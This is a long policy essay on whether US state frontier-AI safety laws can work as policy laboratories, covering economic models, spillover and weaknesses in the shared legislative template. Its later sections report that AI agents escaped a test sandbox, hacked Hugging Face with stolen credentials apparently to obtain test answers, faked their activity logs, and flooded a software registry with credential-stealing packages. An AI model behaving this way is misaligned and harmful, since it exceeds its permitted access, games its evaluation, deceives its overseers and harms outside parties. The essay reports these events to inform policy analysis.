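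The same research gives less support to the free-rider explanation. If states were waiting for one another, a state should experiment less when its neighbors are already experimenting. Bernecker and colleagues found that other states' choices had little effect, whether they defined neighbors by geography, population or ideology. States could still have been free-riding if competition between them offset the effect. But for frontier AI, the welfare evidence suggests that governors' fear of failure is at least as great a concern as their hope that another state will go first. The electoral pattern also has exceptions, such as Newsom's veto of SB 1047 in his last permitted term as governor.

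### One government or many?

Congress could in principle solve the free-rider problem, because it would count the benefits to every state. Strumpf (2002), in *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?*, modeled when a central government would experiment more than separate local ones. In each of the model's two periods, two regions each use either a familiar policy with a known value or a new one with an uncertain value. Local governments care only about their own region, while the central government cares about both but has to use the same policy in both regions.

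Whether central or local governments experiment more depends on how alike the regions are. If a policy that works in one region is likely to work in the other, the central government experiments more, because a central experiment has a good chance of helping both regions and local governments are strongly tempted to wait for each other to experiment. If the regions are very different, a uniform experiment will probably suit one of them badly, and local governments experiment more. Adding regions favors the central government, because each local government has more neighbors to wait for.

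This seems to favor a federal experiment with frontier AI rules, since a given AI model poses much the same risks in Chicago as in Los Angeles. But Strumpf counts a policy tried everywhere at once as more experimentation than a policy tried in one region. That makes sense in Strumpf's model, where everyone knows exactly what the old policy would have yielded. In practice, officials would want some states without the new rules for comparison, as researchers had with the stand-your-ground laws.

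The result can also reverse when there are several untried policies. Each local government then learns more by testing something its neighbor isn't testing, so the wish to use a neighbor's results leads to variety instead of inaction. *Political decentralization and policy experimentation* (Cai and Treisman, 2007) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In one version of its model, states that don't coordinate all choose the experiment that looks most promising and waste effort duplicating one another.

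The two models differ because in Strumpf's, all untried policies look equally good at the start. When one policy stands out, each state would rather adopt it than test a less promising one for everyone's benefit. Cai and Treisman's model seems closer to what happened with frontier AI. One design stood out, though mainly because a governor had already signed it, and New York and Illinois both chose it.

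They also reject the assumption that a central government must treat every place alike. Britain is highly centralized, yet a 2003 survey counted well over 100 pilot schemes there in five years, including payments to students who stayed in school and help for single parents looking for work. In their model, candidates for national office can run too many risky experiments, because they need to win only a majority of districts and can put the risk on the rest. But a frontier model is harder to pilot in a few towns than a payment to students, so this alternative to state experiments is less useful here.

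Strumpf finds that whether governors' ambition for a national reputation leads them to innovate depends on how voters judge them. Ambition increases innovation if voters reward the most successful experiment, but reduces it if they reward whoever has the best results this year, because the familiar policy is then often the safer choice. Frontier safety laws produce few results that voters can see in a year, so most of the credit a governor gets may come from signing one, whether or not it is new or works.

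### Similar experiments and useful results

A state can use its neighbor's results only if it would be willing to adopt the policy the neighbor tested, so more variety is not always better. *Experimentation in Federal Systems* (Callander and Harstad, 2013) models states that choose both whether to experiment and how different their experiments are.

In one model, AI safety policies lie on a line from light disclosure duties to strict controls on releasing AI systems. Two states each have a preferred point on the line. Each chooses a policy, then decides whether to pay for an experiment that may improve it. A successful experiment adds 1 to the policy's value. Each state then keeps its own policy or adopts the other's, and it loses more the further that policy is from its preferred point.

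The two states would do best together by moving their policies toward each other before experimenting. If a state that likes strict rules proves that a shutdown requirement works, a state that likes light ones will probably still refuse to adopt it. Success with something closer to the middle, such as an audit, would be useful to both. If a state's loss grows with the square of the distance between its policy and its preferred point, each state should move by a fraction p(1 − p) of the gap between their preferred points, where p is the chance that an experiment succeeds. This is also the chance that one particular state succeeds and the other fails, which is when the second state gains from copying the first. If p is one-half, each should cover a quarter of the gap, which leaves their policies half as far apart as their preferences. They should not converge completely, because each state's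 compromise always moves it away from the policy it prefers but only sometimes helps the other.

Left alone, moderately similar states instead choose policies that are further apart than their preferences alone would lead them to choose. Each state worries that its neighbor will wait for the result rather than experiment itself, so it picks a policy that the neighbor will find less attractive.

Callander and Harstad propose a central government that lets the two states experiment and then makes both adopt one of the two policies. The last stage is wasteful because a state may have to give up a policy that suits it. But the requirement gives each state a stronger reason to experiment, since a state that doesn't may have to adopt its neighbor's failed policy. The states then have less need to discourage each other from copying.

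Callander and Harstad give a numerical example in which an experiment costs 0.25 and succeeds one time in three. With the preferred points 0.3 apart, their formulas give these results:

| Arrangement | Distance between the two policies | Expected benefit to each state |
|---|---|---|
| Best choices for the two states together | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| States left alone | 0.83 | 0.18 |
| States experiment, then must adopt one policy | 0.56 | 0.21 |

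Harmonization after the trial makes the states better off, but it recovers only about a quarter of what they lose by failing to cooperate, and it helps only under narrow conditions. Unless states benefit from simply having the same policy, harmonization can beat leaving them alone only if experiments are more likely to fail than to succeed. The number of states matters even more. If experiments succeed with probability p, leaving n states alone is always better when n is at least 1/p. At a success rate of one in three, harmonization can't be better with three or more states. With fifty states, it can be better only if the success rate is below 2 percent.

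In a popular account of the theory from Stanford Graduate School of Business (2015), Callander called federal guidance "exactly what's needed to unleash the full power of laboratory innovation", but that is true only in part of the model.

Matching rules can be valuable in themselves, though, and if that value is large enough, harmonization is the better choice in the two-state model whatever the chance of success. Supporters of a national frontier law in effect claim that this value is large, because companies would save money and officials could compare reports. Even without a central government, states make the best choices if a state that copies a successful policy has to pay the right amount to the state that tested it. A federal grant to the first state that tries a new duty might have a similar effect.

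The prediction that states left alone will diverge has not come true for frontier AI. Legislators may have expected large benefits from matching laws, or expected Congress to act eventually and hoped it would choose their text. Or they may simply have borrowed a law without trying to run an experiment. The model does little to justify such borrowing. Its states choose similar policies, but each still runs a separate trial, which can succeed where the other fails. Two states that apply nearly the same text to the same few companies are closer to running one trial than two.

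### The speed of copying

*The Parable of the Hare and the Tortoise*, by Lazer and Friedman, examines how quickly people should learn of one another's solutions. In its computer model, agents work on a complex problem, and the less successful copy the more successful. When everyone can quickly see everyone else's answers, a good answer spreads fast and the group does well in the short run, but the agents then stop looking for anything better. Groups with slower connections do worse at first but overtake the others later.

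The philosopher Kevin Zollman found a similar effect in a 2007 model of scientists choosing between two theories. To apply this to frontier AI, suppose audits prevent more failures than disclosure alone, but the first few audited companies happen to have a bad year. If every state hears the news at once, all of them may abandon audits, and nobody will collect the evidence that would have corrected the mistake. States that hear late would continue their audits for another year or two, long enough for the better results to come in.

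Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor reexamined Zollman's model in 2017 and found that slower communication helps only when there are few researchers, each gathers little data, or the theories differ only slightly. In easier cases, well-connected groups are just as likely to reach the right answer, and they reach it sooner. All three conditions seem to hold for frontier AI laws. Only three states have them, serious incidents should be rare, and it may take years to tell a good reporting rule from a slightly better one.

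That is still a poor argument for keeping states ignorant of each other's results. In Zollman's model, continued testing of the unpopular option protects the group. Illinois could publish every disappointing audit and still commit to five years of audits before deciding whether to repeal the requirement.

Experiments with people have given mixed results. *Collaborative learning in networks* reports 256 online experiments in which groups of 16 solved a complex problem together. Well-connected groups did better, even though the researchers had chosen a type of problem that should have favored poorly connected ones. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *What Makes Groups Successful?*, good connections help when members follow the most common answer but hurt when they all copy the best performer. *Copy or collaborate?* (2025) adds that good connections help when people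 work on a solution together, while slower connections produce better results when people mainly copy. Well-connected groups could get the benefits of both if they collaborated first and copied later.

*Facts and Figuring* (Shore, Bernstein and Lazer, 2015) found that people in tightly clustered networks gathered more varied information but came up with less varied theories. In a later experiment by the same three researchers, which Northeastern University's *Collective Cognition* summarizes, people who saw each other's answers only occasionally had the benefits of constant contact without its drawbacks.

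These findings come from small groups of online volunteers solving puzzles, so they may not apply to legislatures. Still, together they suggest that states should share evidence early and freely but take longer to settle on a common law. The frontier states have done almost the opposite by settling on a text first.

### When three rules miss the same hazard

Variety can also protect states before they learn anything from it. Suppose each of three states has a rule that misses a certain hazard with probability 0.2. If the rules fail independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008. If two states copied the third, the rules fail together, and the chance is 0.2, or 25 times as high.

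Adding a second rule to the common one provides most of the protection. If the two rules are independent, the chance that both miss the hazard is 0.04, which is 0.16 lower than with one rule. A third independent rule lowers the risk by only another 0.032. On these numbers, states have much more to gain from one real alternative than from each having a different law.

Alternative rules can help even if they are worse than the original. If one state keeps the original rule and the other two try independent rules that each miss the hazard 60 percent of the time, the chance that all three miss it is 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.072, well below the original rule's 0.2.

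However, this holds only if one state catching the hazard is enough. If each rule protected only its own state's residents, the expected number of unprotected states would be 0.6 whether or not the states had copied each other. Variety would only change how the failures were distributed, and two weaker rules would make their own states less safe. For frontier AI, one state's discovery would probably help the others, because a company that finds a dangerous flaw in a model will usually fix it for all its customers. The discovery would help less if the state kept the report confidential and the company did nothing.

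Making rules independent is also harder than wording them differently. If half of each rule's chance of missing the hazard comes from a cause all three share, such as relying on what companies choose to disclose, the probability that all three miss it is about 0.10, and half of the risk from copying remains. The same experts advised several governments on frontier AI, and the same companies will supply most of the facts, so laws that look different could still miss the same hazards. An outside auditor who reads the company's internal documents would reduce this dependence more than a new definition or deadline would.

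Differences between rules also help officials notice failures. With three independent rules, there is a 48 percent chance that at least one catches the hazard while at least one misses it, which would give officials a reason to compare them. If the rules are identical and states enforce them the same way, that chance is zero.

### How well the assumptions fit frontier AI

Cai and Treisman write that the idea of states as laboratories depends on a policy that works in one place being more likely to work in another. The frontier laws meet this condition because they regulate the same companies and often the same models, so a test that is useful in Illinois should usually be useful in New York. This makes each experiment more valuable, but it also gives states more reason to wait for another state to experiment first.

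The models' assumptions about evidence fit frontier AI safety much less well. In all of them, someone can tell at least roughly how well a policy has worked. But catastrophes are rare, so states have only partial signs, such as whether audits uncover problems or companies report on time.

Callander and Harstad find that some secrecy can be useful, since a state that can't fully copy its neighbor's success has more reason to run its own experiment. This finding gives little support for sealing incident reports, because in their model a state always learns the result of its own trial. Under the frontier AI laws, even the legislators who wrote the rule may see only a yearly summary.

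The assumption of rapid change fits frontier AI better, and it favors continued variety. Callander and Harstad suggest that a policy area tends to stagnate once a central government takes it over, which does little harm in a stable world but becomes a problem when conditions change. They think this helps explain why the federal government handed much of welfare policy back to the states in the 1990s. Their suggestion about stagnation is a conjecture, not a result of their model, but it agrees with March's simulation, in which a group that had reached full agreement could no longer keep up with change.

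The models also mostly assume that a failed experiment hurts only the place that tried it. Cai and Treisman consider experiments that harm other states too, and find that a central government may then do good by allowing fewer of them. Whether this applies to frontier AI depends on whether a state's rule is stricter or weaker than the template. A stricter rule that fails would probably waste companies' work and delay useful products. If a weaker rule lets a dangerous model cause a disaster, the victims could live anywhere. The case for variety is therefore stronger for duties that go beyond the template, such as the Illinois audit, than for exemptions from it.

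## Can states run experiments on companies that serve the whole country?

Oklahoma's licensing of ice makers, which began in 1925, didn't change the ice sold in Texas. A frontier model is the same product in both states, so a law that changes it in Oklahoma will probably change it in Texas too. The laboratory argument assumes that an experiment stays inside one state, so several critics of state AI laws conclude that it doesn't work for frontier AI.

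Kevin Frazier, a fellow in AI law at the University of Texas, has developed this objection at the greatest length. His *A Framework to Govern AI Innovation* (2025) points out that AI companies don't train a separate version of their leading models for each state. A training run can cost billions of dollars, so a company that changes its training to satisfy California will sell the changed model everywhere. The Supreme Court has tolerated some spillover of this kind. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), it upheld a California law that sets housing standards for pigs whose meat is sold in the state, even if they are raised elsewhere. A farmer can build separate pens for those pigs, but Frazier's *A First Principles Resolution to Distribution of AI Policy Authority* argues that no company can afford to train a separate frontier model for one state.

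Frazier thinks the Constitution forbids states from projecting their laws beyond their borders like this, but concedes in The Regulatory Review's *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy* that there is little agreement about which clause does so. Spillover also makes the results of a state's law harder to interpret, whether or not the Constitution allows it.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued before a House subcommittee that the ideal of states as policy laboratories fails when one or two large states in effect set the rules for everyone (*Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, 2025). He quoted a 1997 article on internet law by Dan Burk, who reasoned that if online services all follow the strictest state's rule, no state can try a lighter one.

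Burk's point is the strongest part of the objection because it implies that states can test rules stricter than the prevailing one, but rarely looser ones. If Illinois requires yearly audits, for example, Texas can't find out how companies behave without them, since the imaginary developer Larkfield would sell the same audited model in both states.

The objection applies to some frontier rules much more than others. New York's abandoned ban on unreasonably risky releases could have changed which models people in every state could use. A duty to report incidents to Illinois does not change the model. Safety frameworks fall in between. Larkfield chooses what to promise in its framework, but a promise to withhold any model that helps novices make nerve agents protects Texans as much as Illinoisans.

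Sanders and Schneier (2025), in *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*, reply that AI companies already comply with different rules around the world, including European ones more onerous than any state's. This is a good answer to the claim that differing laws are unworkable, but it doesn't make a state's experiment easier to interpret, because a company can comply with a local rule by changing its model everywhere. Sanders and Schneier think the strengths of states are "speed and locality". Speed is the better argument here, because California's law is already producing reports, whether or not Congress acts. Locality matters less for frontier models, whose risks are much the same everywhere.

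In *Why Both Sides Are Right—and Wrong—About A Moratorium on State AI Laws* (2025), the journalist Gideon Lichfield likens rules for AI developers to telling Ford what to build, and rules on the use of AI to speed limits. Most state AI laws regulate use, and for them Lichfield makes a good case for "running 50 experiments at once". New Hampshire and Alabama, for example, have banned deepfakes in political campaigns, and researchers could compare campaigns there with those in states that have no ban. But Lichfield accepts a narrow moratorium on laws that constrain developers, which would probably cover much of the template. That gives up too much, because a state can learn from a rule even without another state to compare itself with.

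### No company without the rule

Researchers could measure the effect of stand-your-ground laws because some states didn't have them. But frontier AI laws regulate companies, and almost no similar companies are left uncovered to compare with those that are. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that the Illinois act covers effectively every major frontier developer in the world, because it applies to any developer whose models people in the state can use.

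The more a state's rule benefits people in other states, the less of its effect a comparison between states will show. If audits required by Illinois led Larkfield to cut serious failures of its safeguards from ten a year to six, and it made the same repairs for all its customers, people in Illinois and Texas would both face six failures. A researcher comparing the two states would find no effect, although the audits had prevented four failures a year. If Texas got only half of the benefit, it would have eight failures, and the researcher would find a reduction of only two.

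Smaller frontier developers could be a useful substitute if there were enough of them. Those with revenue of $500 million or less are exempt from the audit duty, so researchers could compare them with audited companies. They could also study a company before and after it grows past that threshold, since it has at least 90 days before the duty begins. This would be a good design with dozens of such companies, but with one or two, nobody could separate the effect of the audit from everything else that changes when a company grows so fast.

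Having more states pass laws doesn't necessarily help either. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that Connecticut has adopted whistleblower protections with the same thresholds as California's. The ban on retaliation took effect in October 2026, and companies must have anonymous reporting channels by January 2027. Although employees work in particular places, a company is unlikely to run an anonymous channel for its Connecticut office alone.

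The GW Regulatory Studies Center describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as an apparently coordinated set, in which California covers transparency, New York adds an oversight office and Illinois adds audits. If that is right, the states have built parts of one system rather than competing designs, and it will be hard to tell how much any one state's part contributed to the results.

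### Five quiet years

Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens would not settle the matter. Imagine that six developers operate under the template for five years without one, which makes 30 developer-years. If every developer has the same yearly chance *p* of causing a catastrophe, and the years are independent, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)^30. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which so clean a record would have only a 5 percent chance:

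(1 − *p*)^30 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

The rule of three estimates the upper bound on a risk, at 95 percent confidence, by dividing 3 by the number of observations without an event. Five years without a catastrophe at any of the six developers give 30 observations, so they can't exclude a yearly risk of almost 10 percent for each developer. At 9.5 percent, the chance that at least one of the six causes a catastrophe in a given year is about 45 percent. To lower the upper bound to 1 percent, the six developers would need about 50 years without a catastrophe.

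Comparing two rules is harder still. If each developer's yearly risk of a catastrophe is 2 percent without audits and 1 percent with them, the chance of no catastrophe in five years is 55 percent without audits and 74 percent with them. Someone who gave even odds that audits halve the risk would raise that probability only to about 58 percent after five years with no catastrophe. A catastrophe wouldn't prove that audits had failed either, because the chance of at least one in five years would be 26 percent even if they worked.

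These figures are also optimistic because they are calculated as if the risk stays constant. Models change so quickly that a safe record in 2028 may provide little evidence about the models of 2032.

### What officials can measure sooner

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and colleagues (2026), describes an "evidence dilemma": acting early may entrench ineffective rules, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report presents SB 53 as a way to address this dilemma, because the law makes companies produce evidence for later laws. On this view, policymakers can learn from a frontier law even if no state serves as a control. Learning this way requires officials to choose outcomes that occur often enough to measure.

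| Comparison | Possible measure | Who has the data |
|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks of different companies | Share of promises that name a test, a threshold and a consequence | Anyone |
| Incident reports under different deadlines | Days from discovery to report; number of later corrections | State officials |
| Audit findings and self-reports | Missed promises that the auditor found but the company had not disclosed | The auditor and the company; the public after redactions |
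| Enforcement by different agencies | Follow-up questions, speed of response and penalties for the same event | Officials in each state |
| Conduct before and after a law starts | Change in the completeness of risk disclosures | Anyone, for published documents |

Frameworks are the easiest to compare because companies write their own. In The Regulatory Review's *The Case for Private AI Governance*, Frazier argues that companies are better laboratories than states. Even a startup may have more users than Wyoming has residents, and it can change a policy without waiting for a legislature. Frazier admits that companies may hide what they learn, especially if a safeguard works but hurts business. The template helps by requiring large developers to publish their methods. But a well-written framework doesn't necessarily make a company safe, so researchers should check whether companies with high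 scores also keep more of their promises.

California could also use the different deadlines to study how reporting speed affects accuracy. Throughout 2026, only California's 15-day limit applied. From January 2027, a company that prepares one report for every state will probably meet the 72-hour limit in New York and Illinois and send California the same text. California could then compare the reports it received in the two years. If the later ones arrive sooner but need many more corrections, the shorter deadline may be making reports less accurate. For a proper comparison, California would need to ask when the company discovered the incident, because SB 53 only requires the form to include the date it occurred. The State of California lists the incident summary as a yearly report with no end date, so consistent records could become more useful over time.

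The number of incidents is a poor measure by itself. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not cover a hack involving OpenAI. Under the law, a loss of control that causes no death or bodily injury is not a critical safety incident unless it qualifies in another way. A low figure in January's summary could therefore reflect the definition rather than safe models. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms, and it announces recommendations for wider incident reporting. If California adopts them, reported incidents will probably rise even if models become safer. Officials could keep the figures comparable by also counting incidents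 under the old definition.

Enforcement may offer the clearest comparison between states. Frazier warns that agencies and courts can apply identical laws differently. This burdens companies, but it would let officials compare responses to the same event. If Larkfield reports to both California and Illinois that a model falsified its logs, California might just file the report while Illinois demands the logs and finds a second incident. The company and model would be the same in both states, so they couldn't account for the difference. The agencies would have to share their findings, however, because the reports are exempt from public-records laws.

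Comparing a company's disclosures before and after a law can also miss the law's effect. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* observes that much of SB 53 codifies what major companies already claimed to do. A company's disclosures might look the same in 2025 and 2026 even if the law stopped it from cutting them. The California Legislature found in 2025 that some developers' reporting was not consistent or sufficient, so researchers might learn more from those companies. But companies with unusually poor reporting may also improve without a law because they have more room to do so.

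### One company, two kinds of evidence

The Illinois audits could provide the most useful comparison, between an outsider's findings and the company's own account of the same conduct. Larkfield's framework might contain 40 promises specific enough to check, such as running a certain test before each release. For California, Larkfield describes the steps it took to fulfill the framework when it releases a model, while for Illinois an auditor examines the records and reports any material deviations.

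In 2028, the first year of audits, Larkfield might disclose that it missed four promises, while the auditor finds those four and two more. The audit would seem to add little. But Larkfield knew that the auditor was coming, which gave it a reason both to behave better and to admit its failures. A better test would use 2027 as a baseline, with an outside reviewer going back over that year's records by the same method:

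| | 2027, before audits | 2028, with audits |
|---|---|---|
| Missed promises that Larkfield disclosed | 1 | 4 |
| Missed promises that the outsider found in total | 10 | 6 |
| Missed promises that Larkfield left out | 9 | 2 |

Larkfield's own disclosures would suggest that its conduct had worsened, since admitted failures rose from one to four. The outside reviews would show that the company had actually missed fewer promises and hidden fewer of those it missed. Illinois does not require a review of 2027, so someone would have to arrange one and persuade Larkfield to open its records.

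The same pattern at all six developers would be fairly strong evidence that something had changed. If each company were equally likely to improve or get worse by chance, all six would improve only one time in 64. But that calculation assumes the companies are independent. A public scandal or a new law could affect them all at once, so the pattern would not show that audits caused the change.

Several other things could distort the result:

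- Larkfield could get a better audit by replacing precise promises with vague ones. Researchers should follow the original 40 promises and record any that disappear.
- Early auditors may miss problems that later ones would catch. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* gives the field roughly a year and a half to build the necessary expertise.
- The two documents don't cover exactly the same things. California doesn't ask for a list of missed promises, so silence in a transparency report is not a claim of full compliance. The audit also leaves out the separate section of the Illinois act on reporting incidents to the state.
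- A new model could make the promises harder to keep, even if the company takes more care than before.

California may also stop being a self-reporting state. Newsom has signed SB 813, which sets up independent verification organizations, and AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors. An analysis for the California State Assembly calls the verification organizations "super-auditors" that can assess whether a model exceeds the minimum requirements. In November 2026, the governor announced recommendations that go further and include mandatory independent testing during training, development and deployment. If legislators make such testing compulsory before 2028, Larkfield will face outside scrutiny in both California and Illinois by the time Illinois receives its first audit, and either state's rules could explain a change in its conduct. New York would still rely on self-reporting,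 but it wouldn't provide a separate comparison because Larkfield is the same company there.

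## What could the shared template get wrong, and who would notice?

Because the laws in California, New York and Illinois share a template, a mistake in any of the assumptions behind it would affect all three states. All three laws use training compute to identify dangerous models and revenue to identify the developers that matter. They set the same threshold for catastrophic harm and let companies write their own standards. Legislators also expected developers to notice and report incidents, and officials to be able to interpret the reports. New York's and Illinois's laws have not yet taken effect, so the evidence comes from California's first year and from Europe.

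### The first year of SB 53

California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish safety frameworks since January 1, 2026, but the state keeps no official list of covered companies to check compliance against. At a hearing on August 10, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", Mission Local reported.

Within six weeks, a watchdog group called the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of not complying. It said in February that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI denied the accusation.

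In July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools, announced a break-in that turned out to be the work of OpenAI's models. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* recounts how it happened. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability, with their usual safety filters off, on a network whose only route to the internet was a service that fetched software packages. The models found an unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They then used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, apparently to get the answers to the test. According to Mission Local, about 1,200 agents (AI programs that pursue a goal without step-by-step supervision) found a shared message board, and 700 of them joined the attack.

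SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report any of this, according to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which receives the reports. A Cal OES deputy director told the August hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold".

The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, nevertheless opened a formal investigation in August and subpoenaed OpenAI on September 29, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports that he then sued the company, alleging that a lack of safeguards had led to the hack. The suit will test SB 53 only to the extent that it depends on whether OpenAI broke a promise in its framework or made a false statement about compliance, because the law prescribes no safeguards of its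 own. Cal OES's first summary of incidents is due in January.

### Compute and revenue

Training compute is a useful trigger because a developer can calculate it before anyone knows what the model can do, and regulators don't have to agree on a test of danger. More compute has also generally produced more capable models. But critics of SB 1047, which used the same threshold, warned that a fixed number could go out of date. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recounts their argument that such a law might cover routine work while missing smaller models trained more efficiently.

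Suppose a dangerous capability takes 4 × 10^26 operations to reach today, and better methods halve that amount every year. After *n* years it takes 4 × 10^26 / 2^*n*, which falls to the law's threshold of 10^26 after two years. Soon after that, a company could train such a model without the law applying. A lower threshold, such as Europe's 10^25, would delay this by log₂(10), or about 3.3 years, but wouldn't prevent it.

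The internal model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face hack may fall below SB 53's threshold of 10^26 training operations. Public data don't show whether it does, according to the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research organization (*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*). If it does and had acted alone, SB 53 would not have required a report even if someone had died. LawAI expects models below the threshold to surpass today's best models in the near future. The threshold also counts only training, so running 700 copies of a model at once adds nothing to the total, although 700 agents can presumably do more damage than one.

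California is unlikely to discover this mistake from its own files, because a developer whose models all fall below the threshold doesn't have to report to the state. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that an earlier draft of SB 53 gave the attorney general power to make rules, but the final version replaced it with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology. The department will therefore need evidence about smaller models from elsewhere. The most promising source is Europe, where the EU's AI Office can apply its strictest duties to a smaller model that it considers a systemic risk. If the office found that a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations could help a novice build a weapon, American legislators would have direct evidence that their threshold was too high. Independent researchers could find the same thing by testing a model whose weights anyone can download.

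In July 2025 a committee of the California State Assembly set the revenue threshold at $100 million to avoid overburdening smaller startups, and legislators later raised it to $500 million. Sparing startups is a sensible aim, but revenue is a poor measure of what a company's models can do. A hypothetical startup could raise $5 billion from investors, earn $300 million in 2027 and train one of the world's most capable models in early 2028. It would need no safety framework that year, because the threshold applies to the previous calendar year's revenue.

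So far this looks like the least serious of the template's possible errors. Every major developer seems to be above the revenue threshold, and a smaller frontier developer must still report incidents. The European duties don't depend on revenue, so a startup that sold its model in Europe would send the AI Office risk assessments that the American states wouldn't receive.

There is also a good argument for regulating companies rather than models. Another paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) compares AI with finance and insurance, where risky products change quickly and American regulators supervise the firms that sell them. The template partly follows this approach by singling out large companies, but only those that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, so a mistake about compute would also mean regulating the wrong companies.

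### A hack below the threshold

A high threshold for harm keeps minor reports from overwhelming officials. A spokesperson for Cal OES told Mission Local that the law was not meant to require a report of every security breach at an AI company. Large companies often face attempted break-ins, and few of these attempts are related to catastrophic risk.

The Hugging Face hack was much closer to the kind of event the legislature had in mind. Models escaped their developer's controls and attacked another company without being told to. But LawAI explains that three of the law's four categories of critical safety incident require actual harm. The categories for stolen weights and loss of control require death or bodily injury, and the one for catastrophic risk requires mass casualties or $1 billion in damage.

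The fourth category, deception of the developer, requires no injury and might have applied. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. The statute excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deception, and OpenAI was testing for hacking, although KQED reported that the exclusion covers this kind of evaluation. The deception must also demonstrate a "materially increased catastrophic risk", which is a harder condition to meet. LawAI argues that a developer cannot judge this with confidence. A developer that wants to avoid reporting can therefore decide in good faith that the condition has not been met.

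The threshold is also poorly suited to the purpose of reporting. The findings in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) describe timely reporting as essential for informing officials of "ongoing and emerging risks". An emerging risk usually first appears in events that hurt nobody. Suppose that models escape their developers' control 40 times a year across the industry, and that one escape in 200 injures someone. A state that receives reports only of escapes that cause injury would get one every five years on average, while a state that receives reports of every escape would get 40 a year and could see fairly soon if a new safeguard had cut the number to 20.

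In this case, the victim, Hugging Face, detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing, according to KQED. Hugging Face could also explain publicly, in technical detail, what had happened. A dental practice or a town council might find that someone had copied its files but never learn that an AI agent was responsible.

### Promises that companies write for themselves

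Companies know more than governments about their own models, and testing methods change too fast for legislators to specify. Ziosi and colleagues say this is why SB 53 lets developers design their own risk management while public bodies check their claims. The phrase for this approach, "trust but verify", comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the expert study that preceded the law.

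The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows what can go wrong. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards against deception and sabotage in models with high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said the new model had reached that level and that OpenAI appeared to have released it without those safeguards. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It had tried to clarify its intent in the safety report it published with the model.

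OpenAI may well have meant what it says it meant, but it wrote the rule, judged whether the rule applied, and explained the rule when it released the product in question. If courts accept a developer's own reading of an ambiguous promise, the attorney general will find it hard to prove a violation. Other companies will then have a reason to write ambiguously, because a vague promise makes them much less likely to face a fine, which can reach $1 million.

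Companies can also weaken their promises without violating SB 53. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause development if their models approached certain limits. KQED reported this soon after the hack. The public can see from the revised framework that a promise has been removed, but the attorney general cannot make the company restore it.

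This is the assumption California's officials have most openly given up. The recommendations the Governor released in November 2026 propose that the state, not the companies, set baseline standards for all AI developers. They would also require developers to have verified plans for shutting down their models, and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

Weak promises are easier to notice than most of the template's other possible failures, because frameworks are public. The Midas Project based its accusation on a comparison of what OpenAI had promised with what it said it had done, which required no access to the company's files. From 2028, the Illinois auditors will also be able to check promises against internal records. They will have to decide what an ambiguous promise means before they can say whether a company kept it, but they cannot fail a company for promising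 too little.

California's new laws on auditors don't yet fill this gap. Neither SB 813 nor AB 1405 requires a developer to undergo an audit (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). The criteria for approving verification organizations under SB 813 are due in May 2027, and the registry of auditors begins in 2029.

### Incidents that nobody reported

Europe's reporting duty is wider than California's, so it partly tests whether a better definition would be enough. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face hack but did not report an incident from May 2026. In that incident, its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. LawAI adds that OpenAI has not said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal in June.

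LawAI traces much of the problem to how the EU's AI Act defines a serious incident. The definition suits finished products, listing harms such as death, disruption of critical infrastructure and serious harm to property, so a hack that damages nothing physical may not qualify. The European Commission's guidelines and the voluntary Code of Practice that OpenAI signed both add serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither is binding.

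It is also unclear how far the Act covers a model that a company has never put on the European market. OpenAI did not intend to release the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face hack, but a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part, and OpenAI released it on July 9, while the incident was under way. LawAI thinks Sol's involvement is more likely to have triggered the duty to report. If the unreleased model had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a better argument for not reporting the incident.

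The RubyGems case does not prove that OpenAI broke the law. The company may have concluded that the incident was not serious in the legal sense, or may not have understood it at the time. LawAI's more worrying explanation is that developers could be reading the duty narrowly. Whichever explanation is right, the AI Office received no report of an event it would presumably have wanted to know about, even though its rule was broader than California's.

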